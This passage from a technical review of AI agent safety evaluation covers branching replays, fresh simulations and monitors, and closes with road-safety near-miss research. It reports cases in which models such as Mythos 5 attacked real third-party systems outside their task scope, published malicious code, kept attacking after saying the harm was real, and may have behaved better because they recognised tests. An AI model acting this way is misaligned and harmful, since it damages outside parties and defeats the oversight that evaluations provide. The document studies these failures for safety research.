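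Mythos 5's answers to questions changed in a similar way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. It later rose to around 30% after a compaction, in which a model replaces an overlong transcript with a summary and continues from there. Shortening the history may have weakened the momentum, but the summary could also have changed the answers by leaving out particular details.

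Opus 4.7's behavior changed more when it was told that access was not permitted than when it saw more evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company's site in about 69% of unedited continuations, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading data, not changing it. A direct note from the operator reduced it to 0%. The published percentages match counts out of 48 continuations. If that was the number, a result of zero is still consistent with a risk of up to 6%.

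### Other models in the same transcripts

To test whether newer models would have behaved better, Anthropic placed nine models at the points just before the harm and let each write a single turn. It also ran fresh simulations, in which the model started a similar task from the beginning. The task could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and another model, called the auditor, simulated the internet. Anthropic counted a fresh run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

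| Model | Declined at Mythos 5's decision point | Declined at the internal model's decision point | Severe harm in fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | about 25% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 31% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | about 25% | 12% |

An evaluator with only the Mythos 5 transcript would have judged Opus 5 perfectly safe at this point, while one with only the internal model's transcript would have thought it almost certain to attack. In fresh runs, Opus 5 did severe harm about a third of the time. The replays also do not rank the models reliably. At the internal model's decision point, Mythos 5 declined more often than Sonnet 5, but it did severe harm nearly seven times as often in fresh runs.

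One reason is that Opus 5 wrote neither transcript. By the internal model's decision point, the transcript already included a long investigation and its conclusion that the internet was a replica. Opus 5 may have accepted a conclusion it would not have reached itself, just as other models followed reasoning that researchers had taken from elsewhere. At Mythos 5's decision point, Opus 5 may have rejected a plan it would never have proposed. Opus 5 could also do harm in fresh runs in ways that neither transcript contains. Anthropic warns that one turn in another model's transcript is not a reliable guide to how a model would behave.

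Results also varied with the point in the transcript. Mythos 5.1 declined 75% of the time at the point where the internal model first turned to its neighbours' systems. At the later point, where the internal model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 backed off in only 14% of continuations. That was still the highest rate, compared with 5.5% for the internal model, less than 1% for Mythos 5, and 0% for the other models. The second test allowed up to ten actions and required the model to reverse an attack already under way, which may be harder than not starting one.

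The models from the incidents tended to do badly when replayed in their own transcripts. At the decision points, Mythos 5 declined less often than any other model tested on its transcript, and the internal model almost never declined in its own. This is partly a selection effect, since Anthropic chose points from which the same model had gone on to do harm. A model's tendency to continue the course set by its own earlier text could produce the same pattern, and these replays can't distinguish the two effects.

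The measured rate depends on the set-up, even for one model at one action. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of the single-turn continuations from its decision point, but acted outside its environment in about 45% of the five-turn continuations from the same action. Allowing more turns can't make a given event less likely, so the two experiments must have used different definitions of the event or differed in some other way, such as the judge or how the state was presented.

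Fresh simulations have their own weaknesses. The auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often deployed models face an impossible task with unclear limits. Rates of bad behaviour also change with the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in 27% of the capture-the-flag runs, but in a second set of tasks, which tempted models to break out of a restricted coding environment, it tried to break out in 70% of runs. Mythos 5 tried less often, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

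### Replaying the blocked attempt

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the worst AISI case. The researchers used the original test's compaction process to summarise the transcript up to just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.

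The researchers made up to 16 edits, each a different sign that the maintainer was a real person, that the internet was live or that the maintainer had no connection with the task. For each model, they sampled 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 continuations, which puts the 95% lower limit on the probability of its doing so at about 89%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 continuations, or 12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%.

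The judge counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts, so these figures are not probabilities of completed harm. The version without edits is also not an exact copy of the original state, because the researchers had already replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", which referred to a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models about their situation at the same points. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it attacked just as often when it continued the task. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was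 clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Repeated questions during the attack gave further evidence that Mythos 5's chances of stopping are correlated. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though the summary contained all 16 edits. Its answers were moving away from the evidence, since a reviewing model judged that the results of Mythos 5's actions pointed against any link between the maintainer and the task in 18 of the 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

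### Two sets of fresh simulations

The AISI team also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran each two to five times per model for the main results. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task. Anthropic also tested four of these models in its fresh simulations.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Severe harm (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
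| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 stands out in both tests, but their results for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm, because Anthropic counted a fake identity as harm on its own. The scenarios and auditors also differed. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before the turn limit. AISI counted those runs as harmless unless the model had already attacked.

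AISI's simulations also started partway through the task. Each opened with an invented summary of earlier, failed attempts, because a similar summary had played a part in the real incident. The results therefore average the branch risk over 100 prepared states, which may differ from the states that real runs reach.

Replays and simulations can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack when the AISI team restarted it from Mythos 5's summary, but it did not deliver malicious code in any of its 500 simulated runs.

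The simulated runs also show differences between models that a pass/fail count leaves out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% on delivery, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks. Its stated reasons for stopping there were mostly practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, and its stated reasons were mostly the limits of the task or the harm an attack would cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models held back by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier or as they become more capable.

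Later OpenAI models attacked more often. GPT-5.6 Sol delivered malicious code in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same order. This fits the idea that incomplete attacks by one model are a sign that its successors will complete them. The support is weak, though, because the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the rates, and the two later models mostly cited scope or harm when they held back.

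### Why a replay does not give a failure rate

A replay measures only the branch risk of one state. To estimate the risk of harm through that state in a fresh run, evaluators would have to multiply the branch risk by the probability that the run reaches the state, as with the office agent's checkpoint. The result would still leave out harm that starts from other states.

Suppose only one of Mythos 5's 43 runs in the AISI test reached a state like the one just before it submitted the malicious code, and the branch risk there is close to 1. That state then contributes about 1/43, or 2.3%, to the failure rate. The 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 12%, and only more fresh runs could make it much narrower.

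The share of all runs that become incidents can be very different from the chance that a model continues an attack it has already started. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents comprising six runs. That is about four runs in 100,000, over many models and tasks. When replayed from one state in one of those six runs, the internal model continued its attack about 95% of the time. These numbers are compatible because they measure different things, so a forecast can't use one in place of the other.

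The first factor, how often a model reaches the decision point, is unknown for a model that did not write the transcript. Nobody knows how often Opus 5 would reach Mythos 5's decision point on its own, so its perfect record there could reduce its overall failure rate a lot or not at all.

Replays are better suited to questions about causes. The continuations with and without a scope reminder started from the same events, so the reminder is the most likely reason for the difference between them. Anthropic is also more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because errors by the model that judges the continuations often affect both conditions equally.

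### Did newer models improve, or notice the test?

A model's beliefs about testing affect these results. It may attack if it thinks its targets are simulated, because it expects no harm, or hold back if it thinks evaluators are testing its conduct.

In every severely harmful run in Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations, the model believed that its targets were not real. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. The model was right that its targets were not real, so a high rate of harm could overstate how often it would harm targets it believed were real. GPT-6 Astra's results are the hardest to interpret, because it stated in 89% of its runs in the AISI simulations that the results of its actions were fabricated.

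But in the real incidents, Mythos 5 and the internal model also believed they were in a simulation, and they were wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model expressed this belief in the company's internal traffic, so it occurs outside tests too.

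Anthropic and AISI both found much less harmful behaviour in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. In its September report, Anthropic attributes the decline in biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target is real, at least partly to changes in training. AISI says it cannot tell whether the improvement comes from better alignment or better recognition of tests. In its simulations, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and recognised one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models did both far more often.

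Anthropic's best evidence comes from training a second version of Mythos 5 from a checkpoint partway through the original's training. The second version trained on a wider range of alignment tasks, including impossible ones that reward the model for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the checkpoint. Because both versions started from the same checkpoint, the difference in training is a convincing explanation for the difference in their scores. However, training on such tasks might also teach a model to recognise alignment tests, and the scores alone aren't enough to rule that out.

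A simple calculation shows how much recognition it would take to explain the whole decline. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. The share of runs in which it must recognise the test is

1 − (newer model's rate) / (Mythos 5's rate).

For Opus 5, this is 1 − 31/82, or 62%, in Anthropic's simulations, and 1 − 1/60, or 98%, in AISI's.

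Published estimates of recognition are lower. The November post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. A recognition rate of 32% would have reduced a 60% attack rate only to about 41%, far above the 1% that AISI measured.

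This is evidence that some of the improvement is real, but it is not conclusive. The audits covered other situations, and a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution may be easier to recognise as a test, especially after the publicity about the incidents. The measurement could also miss recognition that leaves little trace. Finally, the calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to recognise the test in every run, but recognition may be most likely in the runs where an older model would have attacked.

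cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often its latest model recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. Branching could supply one. Evaluators could restart a model just before it first mentions a test and resample until the idea does not return, as Macar's team did with statements about self-preservation. If the attack rate stayed low in those continuations, recognition that the model puts into words could not explain the decline.

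## Risk scores read from recorded runs without resampling

Branching resampling needs an environment that evaluators can restore, and often hundreds of continuations from each state. Several research groups instead score a run's risk from its record alone, or from the token probabilities the model produced during it, which takes far less computing. But most of these scores do not measure branch risk, and none of these groups has tested whether its score predicts failures after release.

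### Finding skipped checks

In a process near miss, an agent reaches the right outcome without making a required check. Rabinovich and colleagues identify the lookups a policy requires using ToolGuard, a program that uses a language model to turn a written policy into code. For the 24-hour cancellation rule, the code looks up the reservation and compares its date with the current time. ToolGuard's developers meant this code to run before an action and block violations, but Rabinovich's team runs it on finished transcripts and searches them for the required lookups.

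Code that searches transcripts for near misses can miscount them. One of the researchers read about 400 transcripts from two agents and found process near misses in 7% of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same results in every case. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex failed to detect many of the agents' lookups, so it put the rates at 17% and 20%.

Six models attempted each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench four times. τ²-bench is a customer-service benchmark in which another model plays the customer.

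| Model | Runs that changed a record | Process near misses among them | Policy violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

The last two columns have a correlation of −0.57, but this depends on a single model. Without GPT-5 chat, the correlation is +0.25.

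Agents most often failed to look up a flight's status before moving a customer onto it. The researchers added the lookup tool because the benchmark lacked one, so the rates might be lower on the original benchmark.

### Counting actions instead of runs

One run can change several records, so later papers count actions rather than runs. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a second model as a guard. Before each action that would change a record, the guard reads the conversation and either allows the action or tells the agent what is missing. *PolicyGuide*, by the same researchers, tracks the whole procedure and tells the agent which step comes next. The table shows the share of completed actions that lacked a required lookup, with GPT-5.4 as the agent.

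| Tasks and runs counted | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, first paper | 33.8% | 29.1% | not tested |
| Airline, second paper, successful runs only | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Retail, second paper, successful runs only | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |

The first paper reports that PolicyGuard reduced skipped lookups on the airline tasks, while the second reports an increase. Both papers report the same success rates for these two systems, so they probably analysed the same runs. The first paper appears to count actions in all runs, while the second counts only those in successful runs, and this difference may be enough to reverse the result.

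A rate of zero can also mislead. On telecom tasks, the program found no skipped lookups for any of the three systems. Two authors then wrote out the full telecom procedure, including the order of the steps. The agent broke this procedure in 65% of its successful runs when unguarded, 76% with PolicyGuard and 37% with PolicyGuide. Most telecom rules concern what the agent tells the customer and in what order, so a search for skipped lookups cannot detect when they are broken.

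### Do skipped checks predict violations?

None of these studies followed a system from its process near misses to its later violations. A skipped check causes a violation only if the check would have ruled out the action. If an agent skips the check on a share s of requests, and a share u of those requests are ineligible, then skipping causes violations on a share s × u of all requests. The near-miss rate measures only s, so predicting violations also requires an estimate of u. For example, an agent that skips the check on 14% of requests would break the rule on 0.14% of requests if 1% of the unchecked requests are ineligible, and on 4.2% if 30% are.

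The two factors may also be linked. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that should look up a patient's membership before calculating a discount. When the patient volunteers that they are a Gold member, virtually all agents skip the lookup. A dishonest patient would say the same thing, so agents may be skipping the check most often in the cases where it is most needed.

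*PolicyGuide* includes a small test in which dishonest customers tried to talk the airline agent into forbidden changes. They succeeded in 20.0% of attempts without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide also had the lowest rate of skipped lookups. But PolicyGuard had fewer successful attacks than the unguarded agent despite having more skipped lookups in successful runs. With 80 attempts per system, the gap between 20.0% and 12.5% could easily be chance.

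Other studies compare rule-breaking with failure in the same run, which is a much easier test than predicting later failures. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) scored how well agents followed their instructions on τ²-bench. One of its scores separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some rule-breaking was too common to be informative. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent broke its instructions by writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which need not affect the outcome.

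In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration, agents opened 27.6% of the relevant policies in successful runs and 29.5% in failed ones. The paper attributes this similarity to the mix of tasks. Agents opened 18.5% of the relevant policies in runs that failed because the agent broke policy, but 66.4% in runs that failed because the agent made something up. Missing checks may therefore help predict policy violations but not fabrication.

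Agents can also run a check and ignore the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long rulebooks, found that they frequently did this. In one case, the agent retrieved every fact it needed and still made the wrong decision. A search for missing lookups would not flag such a run.

Labelling each step as correct or mistaken does not solve the problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs. In 14% of them, the agent solved the task despite a flagged mistake, and in 23% it failed without any single decisive mistake. Of the unsafe actions, 54% occurred at steps labelled correct. Agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of unsafe actions, so their written reasoning would rarely have given a warning.

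### Moves between risk levels

Another approach gives every step a risk level and learns from past runs how agents move between levels. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks. At each step, it recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful tool the agent had used, and whether the agent's actions were reversible. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading a sensitive file is mild, and reading login credentials is elevated. If the agent then sends an email, the level becomes violated.

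The researchers used 285 of the runs, with 2,375 steps between levels, to estimate the probability of each next level.

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one. An agent at the mild level can reach a violation within two steps in three main ways. It can violate immediately, stay at mild and then violate, or move to elevated and then violate:

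0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Over five steps, the probability rises to about 46%.

The chance of eventual violation follows from the same table. If v is that chance at the critical level, then

v = 0.93v + 0.07, so v = 1.

The result is the same for the other levels. Only 186 of Dhodapkar and Pishori's 357 runs (52%) contained a violation, yet they conclude that every agent will eventually commit one if left unsupervised.

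The discrepancy arises because the model has no state for finishing the task safely, so a run can end only in violation. Making violation permanent is reasonable, since a sent email can't be unsent, and branch risk also counts a run as harmful once the harm has happened. But if an agent at the critical level also had a 7% chance per step of finishing harmlessly, its chance v of eventual violation would satisfy v = 0.86v + 0.07, and would fall from certainty to 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits similar chains to agent runs, avoids the problem by including both success and failure as end states.

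The labels also overstate some violations, because they record that an agent sent an email but not what was in it. If the office agent opened the salary file and later emailed only the price list, SafetyDrift would record a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. The recorded sensitivity of the data also can't fall, even if an agent deletes its copy of a sensitive file.

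### Does the current level summarise the past?

A Markov chain is accurate only if the current level reflects everything in the run's past that affects the risk. SafetyDrift's own results show that the level leaves some of this out. The estimated chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3% at the mild level but only 29.5% at the critical level. Agents reached the mild level disproportionately often in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while they reached the critical level in all types of task.

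When the researchers fitted a separate chain for each type of task, the risk at the mild level was 85% for communication and below 5% for debugging and system administration. The combined figure of 46% is not close to the risk for any of these tasks. If 90% of a company's mild states came from technical tasks and 10% from communication, the average risk would be at most 13%.

The order of earlier levels matters too. A model given only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding one more raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that the current level is enough to predict the next.

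A model that wrongly assumes the next state depends only on the current one can still appear to fit the data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two, then fitted chains that used only one. A comparison of how long runs took to succeed rejected none of the 15 chains, while a direct test for memory rejected all of them. The paper has not yet tested its method on raw runs from real agents. Evaluators could check risk levels directly by restarting an agent from several states at the same level, reached in different ways, and comparing their branch risks.

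### How well SafetyDrift predicted violations

Dhodapkar and Pishori turned the separate chains into a monitor and tested it on the remaining 72 runs. It flagged 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the safe ones. Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and 38.2% of the safe ones.

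A rule that flagged only communication and data-handling runs would probably have done as well as the monitor. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in 100% of communication tasks, 80% of data-handling tasks, 4% of system administration tasks and 3% of debugging tasks. The researchers kept these proportions the same in the test set, so it should contain 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging those 40 runs would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flag four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor's.

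The monitor's risk levels may have added no information beyond the type of task, although this evidence does not prove that the monitor flagged the same runs. If the levels added nothing, that would also explain why a version that remembered the previous level got identical results. To show that the levels help, the researchers would need to use them to predict which runs fail within one type of task, because past pass/fail results are enough to show that communication tasks are dangerous.

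### ProbGuard for agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to another system of the same name, describes a monitor for agents that first appeared in August 2025 as Pro2Guard. Instead of risk levels, the monitor uses yes/no facts that an expert chooses for each task. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended for ten minutes, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The monitor uses 30 runs per task to estimate the probabilities of moving between states, and steps in when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

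Before calculating these probabilities, the program normally adds one to the count of every possible move, so that unseen moves don't get a probability of zero. This greatly affects estimates for rare harm. Suppose the robot has visited a state ten times, four moves are possible there, and it has never made the unsafe one. The estimated probability of the unsafe move is then (0 + 1)/(10 + 4), or about 7%.

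In tests with a simulated household agent, 40.6% of runs became unsafe without a monitor, and the agent completed the other 59.4%. With a monitor that stopped the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90%, 2.6% of runs became unsafe, but the agent completed 10.4%. The monitor therefore stopped about 87% of runs, more than half of which would have finished safely. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's instructions, 14.1% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 47.7%.

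The researchers also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 50% it flagged 75% of safe drives, and at 70% it flagged all of them. The 70% threshold also gave the longest warning before a collision, 38.7 seconds.

These false alarms suggest that the probabilities are not well calibrated, although Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say they are. A score is calibrated if harm follows in about 20% of the cases to which it gives a risk of 20%, and likewise for every other value. Branch risk averages to the failure rate, which limits how many safe runs can pass through high-risk states. If the probabilities were accurate, 75% of safe drives could reach a risk of 50% only if at least 43% of all drives ended in a violation. The paper does not show that violations were that common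 in these scenarios.

Thirty runs are also too few for the researchers' guarantees. Estimating the true probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would require 185 to 1,016 runs for driving. Household tasks, under a stricter guarantee, would require 530 to 100,000. An error of ten points would still hide any rare harm. The guarantees also assume that the chosen facts summarise the past well enough, which the researchers name as a primary threat to the paper's validity.

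### ProbGuard for single answers

ProbGuard, a guard model by Huang and colleagues, comes closest to measuring branch risk because it is trained on resampled continuations. Huang and colleagues trained it to predict the share of 16 continuations that a judge labelled unsafe. Its only inputs are the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first 5 to 15 positions in the answer. After training, it scores a new opening in a single pass, without resampling.

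The table gives two measures of calibration after ten tokens, for three models and three collections of prompts. The first is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted share and the measured one. The second is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into ten groups by size and averaging the gap between predicted and measured shares across the groups. Both are zero for perfect predictions.

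| Model answering | PKU | WildGuard | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.004 / 0.007 | 0.012 / 0.013 | 0.027 / 0.035 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 / 0.025 | 0.022 / 0.026 | 0.056 / 0.054 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.023 / 0.028 | 0.033 / 0.047 | 0.069 / 0.099 |

The square root of the Brier score gives the typical error for a single opening. This error is about 12 percentage points for Qwen3 8B on PKU prompts and about 26 for Llama 3 8B on S-Eval prompts. Averages over many openings are more accurate, as the smaller calibration errors imply. For Qwen3 8B on PKU prompts, noise in the measured shares could account for about a third of the Brier score.

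Predictions were worst on S-Eval for all three models. They also got worse with shorter openings and smaller guard models. The largest guard's calibration error fell from 0.023 after five tokens to 0.014 after 20, while the smallest guard's fell from 0.041 to 0.038.

On average, the guard's Brier score was 79.6% lower than the best of 13 alternatives, but most of them were designed to classify text as safe or unsafe, not to predict a share of continuations. A fairer comparison is with a guard that Huang's team trained on the same shares but gave only the text of the opening, not the probabilities. For Qwen3 8B on PKU prompts, the text-only guard had a slightly higher Brier score than the full guard (0.016 vs. 0.014) but a lower calibration error (0.018 vs. 0.025), so most of the improvement there came from training on resampled continuations. The probabilities helped more with Llama 3 8B,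 where they reduced the Brier score from 0.029 to 0.023.

The guard was trained on 3,000 harmful prompts, and the calibration tests used other prompts from the same three collections, so its accuracy on ordinary requests is unknown. Harm is much rarer with those requests, and a typical error of 12 percentage points is too large to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

### Cost, access and meaning

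| Method | What evaluators need | Work for each new run | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching resampling | The model and a restorable environment | Often hundreds of continuations per state | Probability of harm from this state |
| Search for skipped checks | The transcript and written rules | One pass of a program | A required lookup is missing |
| SafetyDrift | Labelled past runs and the type of task | Under 0.001 milliseconds per step for most steps | How often past runs at this level led to a violation |
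| ProbGuard for agents | Past runs and facts chosen by an expert | Under 50 milliseconds per step for household tasks | The same, for this combination of facts |
| ProbGuard for single answers | Token probabilities, and resampled continuations for training | One pass of a guard model | Predicted share of unsafe continuations |

The first three recorded-run methods can work with closed models because they use only what the agent did. The ProbGuard for single answers needs token probabilities, which outside testers often lack.

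A recorded-run score can still be useful if it is badly calibrated, because evaluators can use it to decide where to resample. Suppose they score 10,000 fresh runs at step 10, and the score flags 500 of them. They choose 50 flagged and 50 unflagged states at random, and restart the agent 20 times from each. If 80 of the 1,000 continuations from flagged states end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is

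0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.4%.

This estimate is right on average however poor the score is, as long as evaluators follow continuations to the end and include runs that finished before step 10. A poor score makes it less precise, because more of the harm will come from unflagged states. If evaluators see no harm in 1,000 continuations from those states, the risk there could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. That would add almost as much to the failure rate as the flagged states do. The true upper limit is higher, because 20 continuations from one state give less information than 20 from different states.

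## What near misses have predicted in traffic, nuclear power and aviation

Researchers in older industries have had decades to compare close calls with accidents. The best evidence comes from road safety. Places with more close calls tend to have more crashes, but close calls are a poor predictor of the number of crashes at any one place. Nuclear regulators calculate a measure very similar to branch risk, but there have been too few accidents to check it against. In aviation, the number of reported incidents depends heavily on who chooses to report.

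### Measuring a close call on the road

Traffic researchers call a near miss a conflict and usually measure it in seconds. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. A car moving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the observed time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car clears the middle of an intersection and another reaches the same spot 1.5 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds.

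A gap of zero or less means a crash. Researchers can therefore estimate how often crashes happen from the shortest gaps they observe, using the same extreme value theory as the forecasts for language models. They divide the observation period into blocks of, say, 15 minutes and take the shortest gap in each. They then reverse its sign, so that the most dangerous gaps have the highest values, and fit a distribution with a typical value μ, a spread σ and a shape ξ. The probability of a crash in one block is

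1 − exp(−(1 − ξμ/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

Multiplying this by the number of blocks in a year gives the expected number of crashes per year, without using crash records. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum, and if that maximum is below zero, the model's crash probability is zero.

Another version uses every gap below a threshold instead of the shortest gap in each block. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the two on 4,189 lane changes.

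### Twelve intersections in Indiana

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested the block method on right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They filmed 16 intersections for eight hours each, as described in their full report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*. Automatic video analysis was not accurate enough, so people measured the gaps frame by frame. Four intersections had too few short gaps for a reliable model. For the other 12, the researchers compared their estimates with daytime crashes from 1997 to 2000.

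| Estimated crashes in four years | Actual crashes in four years |
|---|---|
| 0 (six intersections) | 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 7 |
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 3 |
| 6.5 | 6 |
| 9.6 | 7 |
| 36 | 18 |
| 387 | 7 |

Seven of the 12 estimates fell within the 95% interval around the actual count. Four of the seven intersections apparently had no more than one crash, which weakens this evidence because almost any estimate near zero would have agreed with those counts.

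The researchers also report a correlation of 0.93 between estimated and actual crashes, after leaving out the intersection with an estimate of 387. With that intersection included, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.22. Leaving out both that intersection and the one with 18 crashes gives about 0.64. Across the 11 intersections other than the outlier, the estimates add up to 53 crashes and the actual total was 51, but these totals are close only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

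The two worst estimates show how conflicts can mislead. At the intersection with the estimate of 387, rush-hour traffic often backed up into the crossing, and slow cars passed close behind one another. A one-second gap in a queue is much less dangerous than a one-second gap after a driver runs a red light, but the model treated them as equal. Songchitruksa and Tarko had already reduced the estimate from 842 to 387 by removing some of the queue's gaps and refining the model.

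The model estimated zero crashes at the other intersection, which had seven. It rained during the last part of the filming, and drivers seem to have left longer gaps than usual. The model extrapolated from those gaps and estimated that the shortest gap in four years would be about 1.8 seconds.

Small differences in traffic also had large effects on the estimates. At one intersection, the fitted model gives a crash probability of about one in 100,000 for a 15-minute block with three gaps under 4.5 seconds, and about one in 1,700 for a block with four. Eight hours of film was far too little for such a sensitive calculation. For the intersection with 18 crashes, the 95% interval for the estimate ran from 0 to 850 crashes. The researchers estimated from simulations that three to six weeks of filming would predict crashes as precisely as four years of crash records.

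Ranking the intersections worked better than estimating crashes. The researchers calculated the shortest gap to expect in four years at each intersection, and with all 12 included, these gaps had a correlation of 0.63 with actual crashes. But all the crashes had happened before the filming, so neither result is a test of forecasting.

### Near-crashes in 100 cars

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded 100 drivers for a year, as Neale, Dingus and colleagues describe in *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*. A near-crash was any event in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision. A crash was any contact with a measurable impact, however minor.

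Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Near-crashes must have similar causes to crashes, and the two must become more or less frequent together.

The data included 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. Both kinds of event had about two contributing factors on average, such as drowsiness or an icy road, and no factor appeared only in crashes. The main difference was that drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the car ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only five of 14 crashes. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires someone to take evasive action.

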